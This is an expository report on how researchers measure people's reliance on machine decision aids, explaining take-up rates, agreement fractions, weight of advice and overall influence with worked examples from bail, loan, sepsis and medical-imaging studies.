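# Measuring whether people benefit from machine advice

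## The parts of an advised decision

A machine decision aid is a program that recommends an answer to a person, who then makes the decision. Hospitals use such programs for diagnosis, American courts use them for bail decisions, and an investor might consult one before buying a share. The program can do good or harm only through that person's decision, and the person may follow the recommendation, ignore it, or have already agreed with it.

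Studies of whether people benefit from machine advice can measure three separate quantities that are easily confused: how often people give way to an aid that contradicts them, how far the aid shifts their decisions in total, and how much more often they end up right. Telling these apart starts with the parts of a single advised decision. Psychologists had a design for studying such decisions well before the current programs existed.

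### The judge-advisor design

Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, studied people with unequal roles. The "judge" makes the decision, and the "advisor" gives an opinion about it. "Judge" here doesn't mean a judge in court, but one of the favorite test cases does come from a court, so "the person" is a safer term. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains what they thought was missing from earlier research. Research on groups mostly looked at equal partners who reach a decision together, and research on individuals left other people out. Someone who asks a lawyer what to do fits neither, because two people are involved but only one makes the decision.

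The person first gives an answer alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer, which may be the same or different. Researchers collect the first answer because, without it, a final answer that matches the advice could mean either that the person gave way or that they thought so all along. Some experiments collect only one answer. In *Does More Advice Help?*, for example, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) showed participants a film review together with a program's verdict on it. Researchers who use this design have to estimate separately what people would have decided alone.

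An experiment with numbers makes the logic easy to see. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of fifteen historical events. He then showed them each question again, with their own estimate and one that another student had made, and asked for a final estimate. In his sample question, on the year the Suez Canal opened, the person's own estimate is 1905 and the advisor's is 1830. Yaniv measured the use of advice as the fraction of the distance that the person travels:

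weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

The value is 0 for someone who keeps their first estimate and 1 for someone who adopts the advice completely. His students averaged 0.27. A person who moved by that fraction in the Suez question would finish at about 1885. The canal opened in 1869, so the advice would have reduced the error from 36 years to 16. Adopting the advice completely would have left an error of 39 years, slightly worse than ignoring it. Because moving further toward the advice does not always improve accuracy, Yaniv analyzed movement and accuracy separately.

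This structure changes little when the advisor is a program instead of a person, as Lu and colleagues point out, and experiments with AI advice still use it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants choose an option in a personal finance scenario, see the AI's response, and then keep or update their choice. Generalizing from the laboratory to the courtroom or the clinic needs some care, because someone who decides on bail for a living is in a rather different position from the typical participant. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 studies and found that the experimental ones typically follow the same sequence of opinion, advice and revision. It also found that the participants are usually students or laypeople, that most of them receive advice whether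 they want it or not, and that a decision typically takes minutes.

### One case from start to finish

Researchers like to have people predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, because old court data contain the answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used defendant profiles from Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. Each profile gave the defendant's gender, age and race, three tallies of earlier offenses (two of them for juvenile offenses), the current charge and its severity. Participants made a yes/no prediction and rated their confidence in it on a seven-point scale. They then saw a program's prediction with a short written explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show they had read it. Finally, they made a second prediction and rated their confidence in that. The programs were right in exactly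 35 of the 50 cases, and the researchers had picked tasks on which people without help are right 60 to 70 percent of the time, so the advice was useful but wrong fairly often.

In an invented example, a person reads the profile of a 23-year-old man with one earlier offense who is now charged with felony car theft. The person predicts that he won't be arrested again, which is the *initial decision*. The program's prediction, the *advice*, is that he will be. Because the advice differs from the initial decision, it is *opposing advice*; if it had matched, it would have been *confirming advice*. The person reconsiders and answers a second time, and this answer is the *final decision*, whether or not it has changed.

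The remaining part is the *truth*, meaning what the record shows for the following two years. The person doesn't have it when deciding, and neither does the program. Only the researcher does. ("Truth" is a slightly grand word for it. Tsuchiya and Baba asked whether the defendant would reoffend, and a court record can only show the offenses that somebody noticed.)

On a yes/no question, if the advice opposes the initial decision, one of the two must be right, so a person who switches has either corrected a mistake or made one. If the advice confirms the initial decision, both are right or both are wrong. The finance scenarios in the abstention experiment offer four or five choices, so the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, and the person can end up choosing an option that neither of them started with. In some cases in that experiment, the screen shows only "No advice available,"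 which neither opposes nor confirms the initial decision. From here on, this report considers only yes/no cases in which the aid always gives advice.

### Four paths

Ignoring which decisions are correct, a researcher can record whether a person's decision matches the advice before and after the person sees it. The researcher works out the "before" match, since the person hasn't seen the advice yet. These two comparisons give four possible paths through a case. The last column divides 100 invented cases among them.

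| Before the advice | After the advice | What the person did | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| disagrees | disagrees | kept the initial decision against opposing advice | 30 |
| disagrees | agrees | adopted the opposing advice | 10 |
| agrees | disagrees | abandoned the initial decision after confirming advice | 3 |
| agrees | agrees | kept the initial decision after confirming advice | 57 |

In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) sorted 29,800 decisions this way, 50 from each of 596 participants. The cases included defendants.

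The clearest evidence that advice influenced a decision is that the person's initial answer differed from the advice and their final answer matches it. Counting these cases may still slightly overstate the influence, since some people would have changed their minds after a second look at the profile without any advice.

Going from agreement to disagreement is stranger, because the person drops an answer the program has just supported. The person may have slipped with the mouse, had a real second thought, or distrusted the program so much that its support seemed a bad sign. This path is rare, accounting for between 0.6 and 1.2 percent of all decisions in the data of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, depending on the aid.

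On the two paths where the decision stays the same, the advice may still have had an influence. A person who answers "yes" and then sees the program's "yes" may well feel surer, and one who keeps that answer after seeing a "no" may feel less sure. Confidence ratings before and after the advice, like the ones Tsuchiya and Baba collected, can show these changes, but a count of decisions can't.

### Three rates

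Three fractions describe the table.

- The **opposing-advice rate**, *d*, is the share of all cases in which the aid contradicts the initial decision. Here it is (30 + 10) / 100 = 0.40.
- The **take-up rate**, *s*, is the share of opposing advice that the person adopts: 10 / 40 = 0.25. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues call this quantity conditional influence, because it counts only the cases where there was a disagreement to begin with.
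- The **reversal rate**, *r*, is the share of confirming advice after which the person nevertheless abandons the initial decision: 3 / 60 = 0.05.

The shares *d*, *s* and *r* have different denominators: all 100 cases for *d*, the 40 with opposing advice for *s*, and the 60 with confirming advice for *r*. The 0.6 to 1.2 percent from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues is a share of all decisions. Expressed as a share of the decisions that the advice confirmed, as *r* is, it comes to roughly 1.5 percent for every aid they tested. The invented 5 percent is therefore on the high side, and many calculations can treat *r* as zero with little error.

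The value of *d* depends on both the program and the person. If someone else reads the profiles differently, the same program will contradict them on different cases, perhaps on many more. The value of *s* also depends on who receives the advice.

All three rates measure what people did, not how they felt about the program. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, which is a psychological state, from reliance, which is an action. The two often go together, but a person in a hurry may adopt advice from a program she doesn't much trust. So a questionnaire about trust can't replace counting decisions, and a high take-up rate doesn't prove that people trust the program.

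### "Did the aid help?"

Someone who asks this about the 100 cases could have any of three things in mind.

One part of an advised decision is whether the person took advice that contradicted what they already thought. The take-up rate measures this. Here, the person took such advice 10 times out of 40.

Another question is whether the person's decisions changed after the advice. They matched the program's in 60 cases before the advice and in 67 afterwards, because ten decisions changed to match the program's and three that had matched no longer did.

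The table can't show whether the person was right more often after the advice, because it doesn't record which answers were correct. Suppose six of the ten pieces of advice the person adopted were correct, and two of the three decisions they abandoned after confirming advice had been right. Then seven of the thirteen changes turned a wrong answer into a right one and the other six did the reverse, so the person is right in only one more case than before. With the same table, the result could have ranged from a gain of thirteen cases to a loss of thirteen.

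The same set of decisions therefore gives three results, 25 percent, seven cases and one case, and each correctly answers some version of the question. In their review of the older literature, Kämmer and colleagues similarly treat the use of advice and the outcomes of advised decisions as separate stages, though a single study can cover both.

Numerical estimates like Yaniv's allow a weight of advice for every question, but a yes/no answer can't move part of the way toward the advice. Chang (2014), in *Is It Best to Have It All*, calls the first kind judgment tasks and the second kind choice tasks, a distinction she takes from Bonaccio and Dalal's review *Advice taking and decision-making* (2006). According to Treffenstädt, researchers usually measure advice taking in a series of choice tasks as the share of final decisions that match the advice. He finds this older measure coarse unless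 people make many decisions. A more basic problem is that it includes decisions that matched the advice from the start. In the invented cases the share is 67 percent, but someone who never looked at the advice and kept every initial decision would have scored 60 percent.

### Two aids

Even when correctly defined, the measures can rank two programs in opposite orders. For example, programs A and B each advise the same person on the same 100 defendants. Program A contradicts the person in 20 cases, and the person adopts its advice in 10 of them. Program B contradicts the person in 50 cases, and the person adopts its advice in 15. For simplicity, the person never changes a decision that the program confirms.

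B has changed 15 of the person's decisions and A has changed 10, but A's take-up rate makes it look much more persuasive. The person switches to A's advice in 50 percent of disagreements and to B's in 30 percent, and would quite likely call A the more persuasive program if asked. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found the same reversal with real participants.

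## How often people take opposing advice

The take-up rate is the share of cases with opposing advice in which people switch to that advice. Some papers seem to use a different denominator, which can change the rate considerably.

Suppose one person decides 50 cases with one aid:

| | Opposing advice | Confirming advice | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision matches the advice | 6 | 35 | 41 |
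| Final decision differs from the advice | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 15 | 35 | 50 |

The take-up rate is 6 / 15, or 40 percent. Dividing the same six switches by all 50 decisions gives 12 percent. The share of final decisions that match the advice, which papers on AI advice call the *agreement fraction*, is 41 / 50, or 82 percent. Treffenstädt finds this older measure coarse.

Since most of those matches existed before the person saw any advice, someone else could have a higher agreement fraction without ever switching to the aid's answer. If the aid contradicted her in only five of 50 cases and she rejected its advice every time, her agreement fraction would be 90 percent and her take-up rate zero.

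Researchers usually trace the *switch fraction*, a common name for the take-up rate, to Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach's *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). The paper's large randomized experiments with laypeople measured trust in a model partly by asking participants about it and partly by how often they changed a prediction to match the model's. Trust depended on both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed, and the observed accuracy could change the effect of the stated figure. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) reported both switching and agreement, and treated switching as the stricter measure of trust because it requires a deliberate change of mind.

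### Which denominator a paper uses

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define the switch fraction as the number of decisions in which the user switched to agree with the system, divided by the number with initial disagreement. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) also looks only at cases in which the initial decision differs from the AI's prediction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, describes the switch fraction more loosely, as the percentage of decisions in which users change their initial decision after seeing the advice. Read literally, this definition gives 12 percent for the table above instead of 40. It would also count people who go against the advice by abandoning an initial decision that it confirmed.

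Tsuchiya and Baba define it as the proportion of cases in which participants changed their answer to match the AI's, which could mean either fraction. Their results settle the matter, with a little algebra. If people almost never abandon a decision that the aid has confirmed, then the final decisions that differ from the advice are just the opposing cases in which the person stood firm. With *A* for the agreement fraction, and *d* and *s* for the opposing-advice rate and the take-up rate as before:

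1 − A = d × (1 − s), so d = (1 − A) / (1 − s)

The switch fraction is almost certainly a share of disagreements, not of all decisions. One group in the study predicted, with a single AI adviser, whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Their agreement fraction was 0.86 and their switch fraction 0.54. If 0.54 is a share of disagreements, the adviser disagreed with them in 0.14 / 0.46, or about 30 percent, of cases, which is plausible. If it is a share of all decisions, the adviser disagreed with them in at least 54 + 14 = 68 percent of cases. But the adviser was wrong in 30 percent of cases, and participants were initially wrong in about 36 percent across the study's tasks. On a yes/no question, two parties with those error rates can disagree in at most 66 percent of cases, and only if they are never wrong on the same case.

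The choice of denominator matters when comparing papers. In the study by He and colleagues, 249 participants answered difficult logic questions and averaged 0.665 on agreement and 0.453 on switching. By the same algebra, the advice contradicted them in roughly 61 percent of cases, so their switches made up about 28 percent of all decisions. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from averages of individual scores. A paper that divided switches by all decisions would have reported about 28 percent for the same behavior that He and colleagues report as 45 percent.

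### When the advice is a number

For numerical estimates, the counterpart of the take-up rate is Yaniv's weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their initial estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. If a person values a used car at $8,000, sees the aid's estimate of $10,000 and settles on $8,500, the weight is 500 / 2,000 = 0.25.

The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the denominator is then zero. The formula therefore can't be used for confirming advice, such as an aid that also says $8,000. Advice close to the initial estimate causes more trouble in practice, because the formula still produces a number. If the aid says $8,100 and the person thinks again and goes to $8,500, the weight is 500 / 100 = 5, although the advice can hardly explain such a large change.

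People can also move past the advice. If someone first estimates $8,000, receives advice of $10,000 and settles on $11,000, the weight is 1.5. This can be reasonable. A person who knows the car has a new engine may conclude that the advice is still too low because the aid's estimate didn't include it. The weight is negative when a person moves away from the advice.

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, note that researchers typically cap the weight at a magnitude of 1. They chose a cap of 5 to capture people who end up more confident than their adviser. The choice of cap can change the average. If nine people ignore the advice and one has a weight of 5, the average is 0.5, the same as if all ten had moved halfway to the advice. With a cap of 1, the average would be 0.1.

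An average also doesn't show how many people moved toward the advice at all. Yaniv's students had an average weight of 0.27, which could mean that everyone moved about a quarter of the way or that about a quarter of them adopted the advice completely and the rest ignored it. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore separate two stages. A person first decides whether to use the advice (activation) and then how far to move toward it (integration).

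In the experiment, crowdworkers dated paintings, recognized cities, spotted sarcasm and guessed incomes. Each question had two possible answers, and participants answered on a slider that ran from "definitely" one to "definitely" the other. They then saw advice and could move the slider. The advice was always the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, but some participants saw it labeled as coming from an AI and others saw it labeled as coming from people. Participants counted as activated if they moved the slider by at least the width of its knob, 3.5 percent of the scale.

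Labeling advice as "AI" or "human" changed how often people revised their responses. On the paintings, 52.3 percent of responses changed after "AI" advice and 46.0 percent after "human" advice, with similar gaps for cities and incomes. For sarcasm, the only task on which participants generally expected people to do better than an AI, the figures were 34.0 percent for "AI" advice and 39.8 percent for "human" advice. Among the responses that did change, the weight of advice did not differ significantly between the labels on any of the four tasks. This suggests that the label mainly affected whether people changed their responses, though it may also have affected how much they changed them.

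The activation rate can differ from the take-up rate because it includes responses in which the advice favored the same answer as the person, and movements that leave the decision unchanged. Suppose that 0 on the slider means "definitely Baroque", 100 means "definitely Romantic" and the advice is at 80. A person who starts at 20 and moves a quarter of the way to the advice ends at 35, still on the Baroque side. Someone who starts at 44 and moves the same fraction ends at 53, on the Romantic side. Both are activated and have a weight of 0.25, but only the second has taken the opposing advice. The take-up rate on a yes/no question therefore depends on people's willingness to listen, how far they move and how sure they were at the start.

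### What explanations do to the take-up rate

If people first decide whether to use advice at all, the way an aid presents its reasons might affect that decision. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analyzed data from 283 people who each predicted whether 15 students at a Portuguese university would graduate or drop out, based on their grades, credits, family background and debts. After each prediction, participants saw the AI's prediction, which was right in 11 of the 15 cases, and decided again. One group saw only the AI's prediction. The others also saw which facts had counted for and against it, shown as colored highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or a written text.

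Participants took opposing advice 42.9 percent of the time. They took it 48 percent of the time when it was correct and 34 percent when it was wrong, and their accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 percent. Highlighting had no clear effect. According to the paper, people were 4.9 times as likely to switch with a bar chart as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as likely with a text explanation.

Those multiples come from a logistic model, so they apply to the *odds* of switching (the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching), not to the take-up rate. For a participant who has no prior experience with AI and gets no explanation, the model's baseline odds are 0.574, a take-up rate of about 36 percent. Multiplying by 6.54 gives odds of 3.75, or about 79 percent. The text therefore roughly doubled the take-up rate for these participants, which is still a very large effect. But the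 estimate is imprecise, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 2 to nearly 22. The text had a much smaller effect on participants with AI experience.

Some of the apparent effect of charts and texts could also come from a change in how the AI's predictions were made. The groups with no explanation and with highlighting came from a first round of the study, in which the researchers scripted the predictions. The groups with charts and texts came from a later round, in which a real statistical model made them. Both versions had the same accuracy, but they may not have made their mistakes on the same students.

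The explanations mattered mainly when the advice opposed the participant. People spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI had agreed with them. The researchers also hid an instruction in one of the explanations to check whether participants were reading, and 87 percent of those shown the instruction missed it. In all of those cases, the AI had confirmed the initial decision.

### Cases that strain the definition

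When a question has more than two options, a person can change their initial answer without adopting the advice. He and colleagues used logic questions with four answers each. If a participant picks B, the AI recommends C and the participant ends up with D, their formula counts the case in the denominator but not the numerator, as if the participant had stayed with B. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which also uses multiple-choice questions, frames the decision as a choice between switching to the language model's answer and keeping one's own, which leaves out participants who switch to a third answer.

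The take-up rate doesn't count switches to an answer other than the recommended one, which seems right, since the person didn't take the advice. But the advice may well have prompted the switch, and the take-up rate alone wouldn't show that. Suppose people receive opposing advice 40 times, switch to the recommended answer 10 times, and switch to some other answer 4 times. The take-up rate is 25 percent, but people changed their answers 35 percent of the time. A study with several options ought to report both rates.

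It is harder to account for people who would have changed their minds anyway. On a yes/no question, anyone who changes their answer after opposing advice ends up with the advised answer, so the take-up rate includes switches the advice didn't cause. If people switch in 10 of 40 cases, the take-up rate is 25 percent. But if 3 of them would have switched on a second look alone, the advice caused only 7 switches, or 17.5 percent.

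People rarely change their minds when the aid agrees with them. They did so in 0.68 percent of cases in Spillner and colleagues' data, and *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) likewise found that participants almost never switched after confirming advice. Second thoughts may still be common enough to matter when the advice is opposing, because confirmation gives people a reason to stop thinking, and opposing advice probably falls more often on difficult cases, where people waver. Spontaneous changes could be a good deal more common in those cases, but measuring how common requires having people decide the same cases twice without advice.

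Take-up rates are also imprecise when they are based on few disagreements. If an aid contradicts someone five times, the rate can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent. A person who would take opposing advice 40 percent of the time in the long run has about a one in six chance of scoring either 0 or at least 80 on five such cases. He and colleagues gave their participants questions in batches of six, and their averages imply about four disagreements per person in the first batch. With so few, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of around 0.25 between people with identical habits. The actual standard deviations were not much larger, between 0.28 and 0.32 depending on the group, so individual scores in that study are a poor measure of each person's habits.

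This problem affects whole studies too. When *Why not both?* (2023) limited its analysis to disagreements, its statistical power fell so far that the tests found no significant differences. The limit is still necessary, but an experiment then needs many more cases than it would if every case counted.

Few disagreements also make it important how a study combines people. Suppose an aid contradicts one participant twice, and she switches both times, while it contradicts another 18 times, and he switches three times. The average of their individual rates is 58 percent. Pooling their cases gives 5 switches out of 20, or 25 percent. The average describes the typical participant and the pooled figure describes the typical disagreement, and neither is wrong, but a reader needs to know which one the paper reports. (Someone the aid never contradicts has no take-up rate at all, and drops out of the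 average.)

### Panels of AI advisers

An aid can also consist of several advisers, as when someone puts the same question to several chatbots. In the main experiment of Tsuchiya and Baba, 260 participants each predicted either incomes, repeat offenses, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. They got advice from one, three or five AIs, which were simple decision trees with explanations written by a language model. With panels, participants counted as taking the advice if they switched to the majority's answer.

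More advisers didn't reliably produce more switching. The average take-up rates for one, three and five advisers were 54, 64 and 60 percent on income, 33, 40 and 40 percent on repeat offenses, and 43, 45 and 40 percent on dating. None of the differences within a task was significant. But the agreement fraction on repeat offenses rose significantly, from 0.80 with one adviser to 0.85 with five. The researchers didn't count this as greater reliance, since none of their other measures rose with it. By the algebra above, the majority of five contradicted participants in about 25 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for the single adviser, so part of the extra agreement probably existed before anyone saw the advice.

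What did matter was how the panel voted. The table gives the average take-up rates, in percent, for each split.

| Task | 3 to 0 | 2 to 1 | 5 to 0 | 4 to 1 | 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84 | 44 | 88 | 74 | 30 |
| Repeat offenses | 56 | 28 | 67 | 38 | 21 |
| Dating | 63 | 35 | 65 | 42 | 28 |

Participants were far more likely to take opposing advice from a unanimous panel than from a divided one. In panels of five, a single dissenter sharply reduced how often they took it on two of the three tasks. A two-to-one majority persuaded people less often than a lone adviser did on the same task.

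The researchers assigned people to panel sizes at random, but the splits arose from the cases, so this isn't quite an experiment on unanimity. Several decision trees are likely to agree where the profile points clearly one way, and unanimous panels were highly accurate. A participant whom all five contradicted may therefore have misread an easy profile and noticed the mistake on looking again. But easy profiles can't explain why, when all five were wrong about an income, participants who had initially been right kept their answer only about 20 percent of the time. The 88 percent for unanimous panels of five on income also comes from few cases. The agreement fraction there was 0.99, so the panel can have contradicted participants only about one time in ten.

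The panels had a modest effect on accuracy. Participants started at about 64 percent correct across the tasks. On the income task, those with three advisers finished at 73.7 percent and those with one at 70.6 percent. On the dating task, the medians were 68 percent with three advisers and 64 percent with one. Panel size made no significant difference on the repeat-offense task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. Participants with five advisers improved on all three tasks when the panel split four to one, but on none when it split three to two. Those with three advisers improved after both unanimous and divided advice, except after unanimous advice on the income task, where their initial decisions were already good.

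## How far an aid shifts final decisions

The take-up rate covers only the cases in which an aid contradicts someone. A hospital that wants to know how much a program changes its diagnoses needs a figure for all its cases, including the many in which the program and the doctor agreed from the start. That figure is the *overall influence*:

overall influence = agreement with the advice after seeing it − agreement before seeing it

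On a yes/no question, agreement with the advice rises when a person switches to the advised answer and falls when a person switches away from an answer that the advice confirmed. Overall influence is therefore the number of switches to the advice minus the number of switches away from it, divided by the total number of cases. The *gross switching rate* is the share of all decisions that changed in either direction.

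Suppose two loan officers each decide 50 applications with the same program, and each changes nine decisions.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the advice | 8 | 5 |
| Switches away from the advice | 1 | 4 |
| Gross switching rate | 18% | 18% |
| Overall influence | 14 points | 2 points |

B changed her mind as often as A did, but her decisions match the program's barely more often than before. She may take its approval as a warning on some kinds of loan, or she may just waver a lot. Low overall influence can mean that nobody changed their decisions or that the changes canceled out, and the gross switching rate shows which happened.

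People rarely abandon a decision that the aid has confirmed, so the gross switching rate and overall influence are often close. When they are, overall influence is roughly the opposing-advice rate times the take-up rate. The two measures can differ more when a question has several options, because a switch to a third answer after opposing advice counts toward the gross switching rate but not toward overall influence.

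### High agreement without influence

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They first compared its recommendations with what doctors had done for 6,928 past patients. The program matched the doctors' decisions on vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) 90.5 percent of the time and on fluids 67.6 percent of the time. The doctors had not used the program, so it did not influence these decisions.

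An aid in daily use can produce the same pattern. Suppose a bank builds one program from its loan officers' past decisions and another from repayment records, then tests each on 100 applications.

| | Built from past decisions | Built from repayment records |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the advice | 90% | 55% |
| Agreement after the advice | 90% | 75% |
| Overall influence | 0 points | 20 points |

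If the bank records only final decisions, it will see that they match the first program's advice 90 percent of the time and the second's 75 percent, and conclude that its officers follow the first program more closely. In fact the officers kept every initial decision, so neither program influenced them. The first program also contradicted only 10 percent of their initial decisions, so its influence could not have exceeded 10 points even if they had given way every time.

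For experiments that didn't record initial decisions, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a control group as a substitute.

### Four medical studies

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), propose a set of measures that start from whether the initial decision, the advice and the final decision were each right or wrong. Many of the measures concern whether people changed their minds for the better. Four of them describe how far decisions moved:

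- **Percent of agreement** is the agreement fraction.
- **Dominance strength** is the gross switching rate.
- **Deference strength** is the number of switches to the advice, divided by all recommendations. (The paper equates this with the switch fraction, despite the different denominator.)
- The **influence index** is the change in agreement after a correction for chance.

Two people who answer yes/no questions by tossing coins will agree about half the time. A chance-corrected measure, such as Krippendorff's alpha, therefore rescales agreement so that 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement:

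corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is 50 percent and observed agreement rises from 60 to 67 percent, chance-corrected agreement rises from 0.20 to 0.34. The influence index is then 0.14, twice the overall influence of 0.07. If most cases have the same answer and chance agreement is 80 percent, the index is five times the overall influence. An index from one paper therefore can't be compared with a simple difference from another.

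Campagner and colleagues applied the measures to four experiments in which clinicians made a decision, saw advice from an aid that was right 70 to 80 percent of the time, and decided again. The paper reports 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, but the four samples it describes add up to 314 people. In the table, overall influence is calculated from the two switching rates.

| Study | Clinicians | Final agreement | Gross switching | Switches to the advice | Overall influence | Influence index |
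|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel videos | 274 | 81% | 8% | 7% | 6 points | 0.13 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 72% | 24% | 19% | 14 points | 0.27 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 10% | 10% | 10 points | 0.18 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 6% | 3% | 0 points | 0.00 |

Final agreement with the aid was highest for the bowel videos and nearly the lowest for the X-rays, but the advice moved the X-ray decisions more than twice as far as the video decisions. Working backward gives the clinicians' agreement with the aid before they saw its advice, which was about 75 percent for the videos and about 58 percent for the X-rays.

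The X-ray result is shaky, though. Seven orthopedists judged 12 images each, so the 24 percent is about 20 changed decisions. The paper's 95 percent confidence interval for the residents' gross switching rate, 31 to 32 percent, is far too narrow. At most five residents took part, and their 60 decisions would give an interval more than 20 percentage points wide.

The zero for the MRI scans is doubtful too. The paper also divides the radiologists into four groups by how confident they were and whether the advice came with an explanation. Across these groups, the influence index runs from 0.07 to 0.18, and radiologists switched to the advice in 4 to 10 percent of decisions, which can't average out to 3 percent. The advice probably had a small influence on the radiologists rather than none.

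The ECG study gives a more convincing example of how agreement rates can understate differences in how much an aid changes decisions. Participants made an initial diagnosis, decided again after seeing the aid's diagnosis, and decided a third time after seeing an explanation. At the second decision, novices had switched to the aid's answer in 25 percent of cases and experts in 6 percent. Their agreement rates differed less, at 82 percent for novices and 72 percent for experts, because novices had agreed with the aid less often at the first decision (roughly 57 percent against 66 percent).

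After seeing the explanation, novices changed only another 5 percent of their decisions and experts another 2 percent. Campagner and colleagues interpret this as evidence that plain advice changes more decisions than explained advice. The study can't show that, because the explanation always came after the plain advice, when the people easiest to persuade had already switched.

The influence index counts a switch to wrong advice the same as a switch to right advice, yet the paper also describes the studies with a high index as the ones that benefited most from the advice. Among the orthopedists, the less confident ones had the highest index, 0.46, but they changed right answers to wrong ones slightly more often than wrong answers to right ones.

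### When people adapt the advice

All these measures depend on whether a decision matches the advice, and a treatment plan can match it in part. After their comparison with past patients, Sivaraman and colleagues ran an experiment with 228 American critical care physicians. They wrote descriptions of six real patients, choosing complex cases because the program had done well on patients overall but much less well on complex ones. Each physician decided four to six of the cases.

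For each patient there were 14 to 16 possible plans. Most were squares on a grid, with the amount of fluid along one side and the number of vasopressors along the other. A few were conditional, such as giving some fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient doesn't respond. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice:

- **Recommended Treatment:** the one plan with the lowest estimated risk of death.
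- **Options to Consider:** two or three low-risk plans.
- **Options to Avoid:** one to three high-risk plans.

Each physician decided one randomly chosen case without advice. These decisions are the baseline, since no physician gave an initial plan before seeing the advice. The experiment can therefore measure how the physicians' choices shifted as a group, but not which physicians changed their minds.

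The researchers sorted the chosen plans into those the program had mentioned, adjacent plans (one step away on the grid), and all others. They also divided the cases by whether the advice was good or poor, based on five sepsis experts' ratings of every plan. The table gives the shares for Recommended Treatment.

| Plan chosen | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended plan | 8.0% | 26.8% |
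| An adjacent plan, all cases | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| An adjacent plan, good advice | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| An adjacent plan, poor advice | 25.5% | 38.8% |

Counting adopted plans gives an overall influence of 18.8 points, but it treats the other 73 percent of decisions as if the physicians had ignored the advice. The share of plans adjacent to the advised one was steady overall, but it fell by 27 points when the advice was good and rose by 13 points when it was poor. The fall presumably came from physicians who would have chosen an adjacent plan and instead adopted the advised one. The rise probably came from physicians who would have chosen a more distant plan and moved only partway toward the advice. The rise was not statistically significant by itself (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two shifts was.

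For one patient, a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, a single recommendation raised the share of physicians who chose a conditional plan by 24 percentage points, although the program could not recommend conditional plans. Counting how often physicians adopted the recommended plan would miss these decisions.

The partial moves mattered for the patients in the written cases because, when the advice was poor, an adjacent plan was far more likely than a more distant one to be among those the experts rated best. Physicians given a single recommendation chose one of the best-rated plans 56.3 percent of the time. They would have done so 31.8 percent of the time if they had always followed the program.

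The evidence for this account is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The researchers added the analysis of adjacent plans after collecting the data, and judging by the shares in the table, the single recommendation was good for only about two of the six patients.

Counting adopted plans works better with Options to Consider. Physicians chose a mentioned plan 38.5 percent of the time, against 15.6 percent without advice, and the share rose under both good and poor advice. With Options to Avoid, following the advice means not choosing a mentioned plan, so the formula for overall influence must be reversed. When the program warned against a high-quality plan, the share choosing a mentioned plan fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent.

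At least two measures would capture partial moves. One scores each part of a plan separately, which suits this experiment because physicians tended to accept the advice on fluids and adjust the advice on vasopressors. Another counts the grid steps between the chosen plan and the recommended one. Suppose that, without advice, one physician in ten chooses the recommended plan, three are one step away and six are three steps away. With advice, one still chooses it, six are one step away and three are three steps away. The overall influence is zero, but the average distance falls from 2.1 steps to 1.5.

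Distance counts more fluid and another drug as equally large changes, and conditional plans have no obvious place on the grid. It also misses physicians who think again because of the advice but choose something unrelated to it. Seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder or reassess the patient, and one of them felt that "someone else was watching over me." To capture that effect, researchers would have to compare the whole distribution of choices with and without advice, but with so many possible plans and so few decisions, much of the difference would be due to chance.

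### Confidence and consistency

Advice that changes only a person's confidence can still affect what they do. For example, a doctor who feels surer of her diagnosis may skip a test she would otherwise have ordered. Campagner and colleagues include such changes in their definition of influence but leave confidence out of their influence index. One of their measures of appropriate reliance does count a rise in confidence as appropriate when the person is right and the aid agrees.

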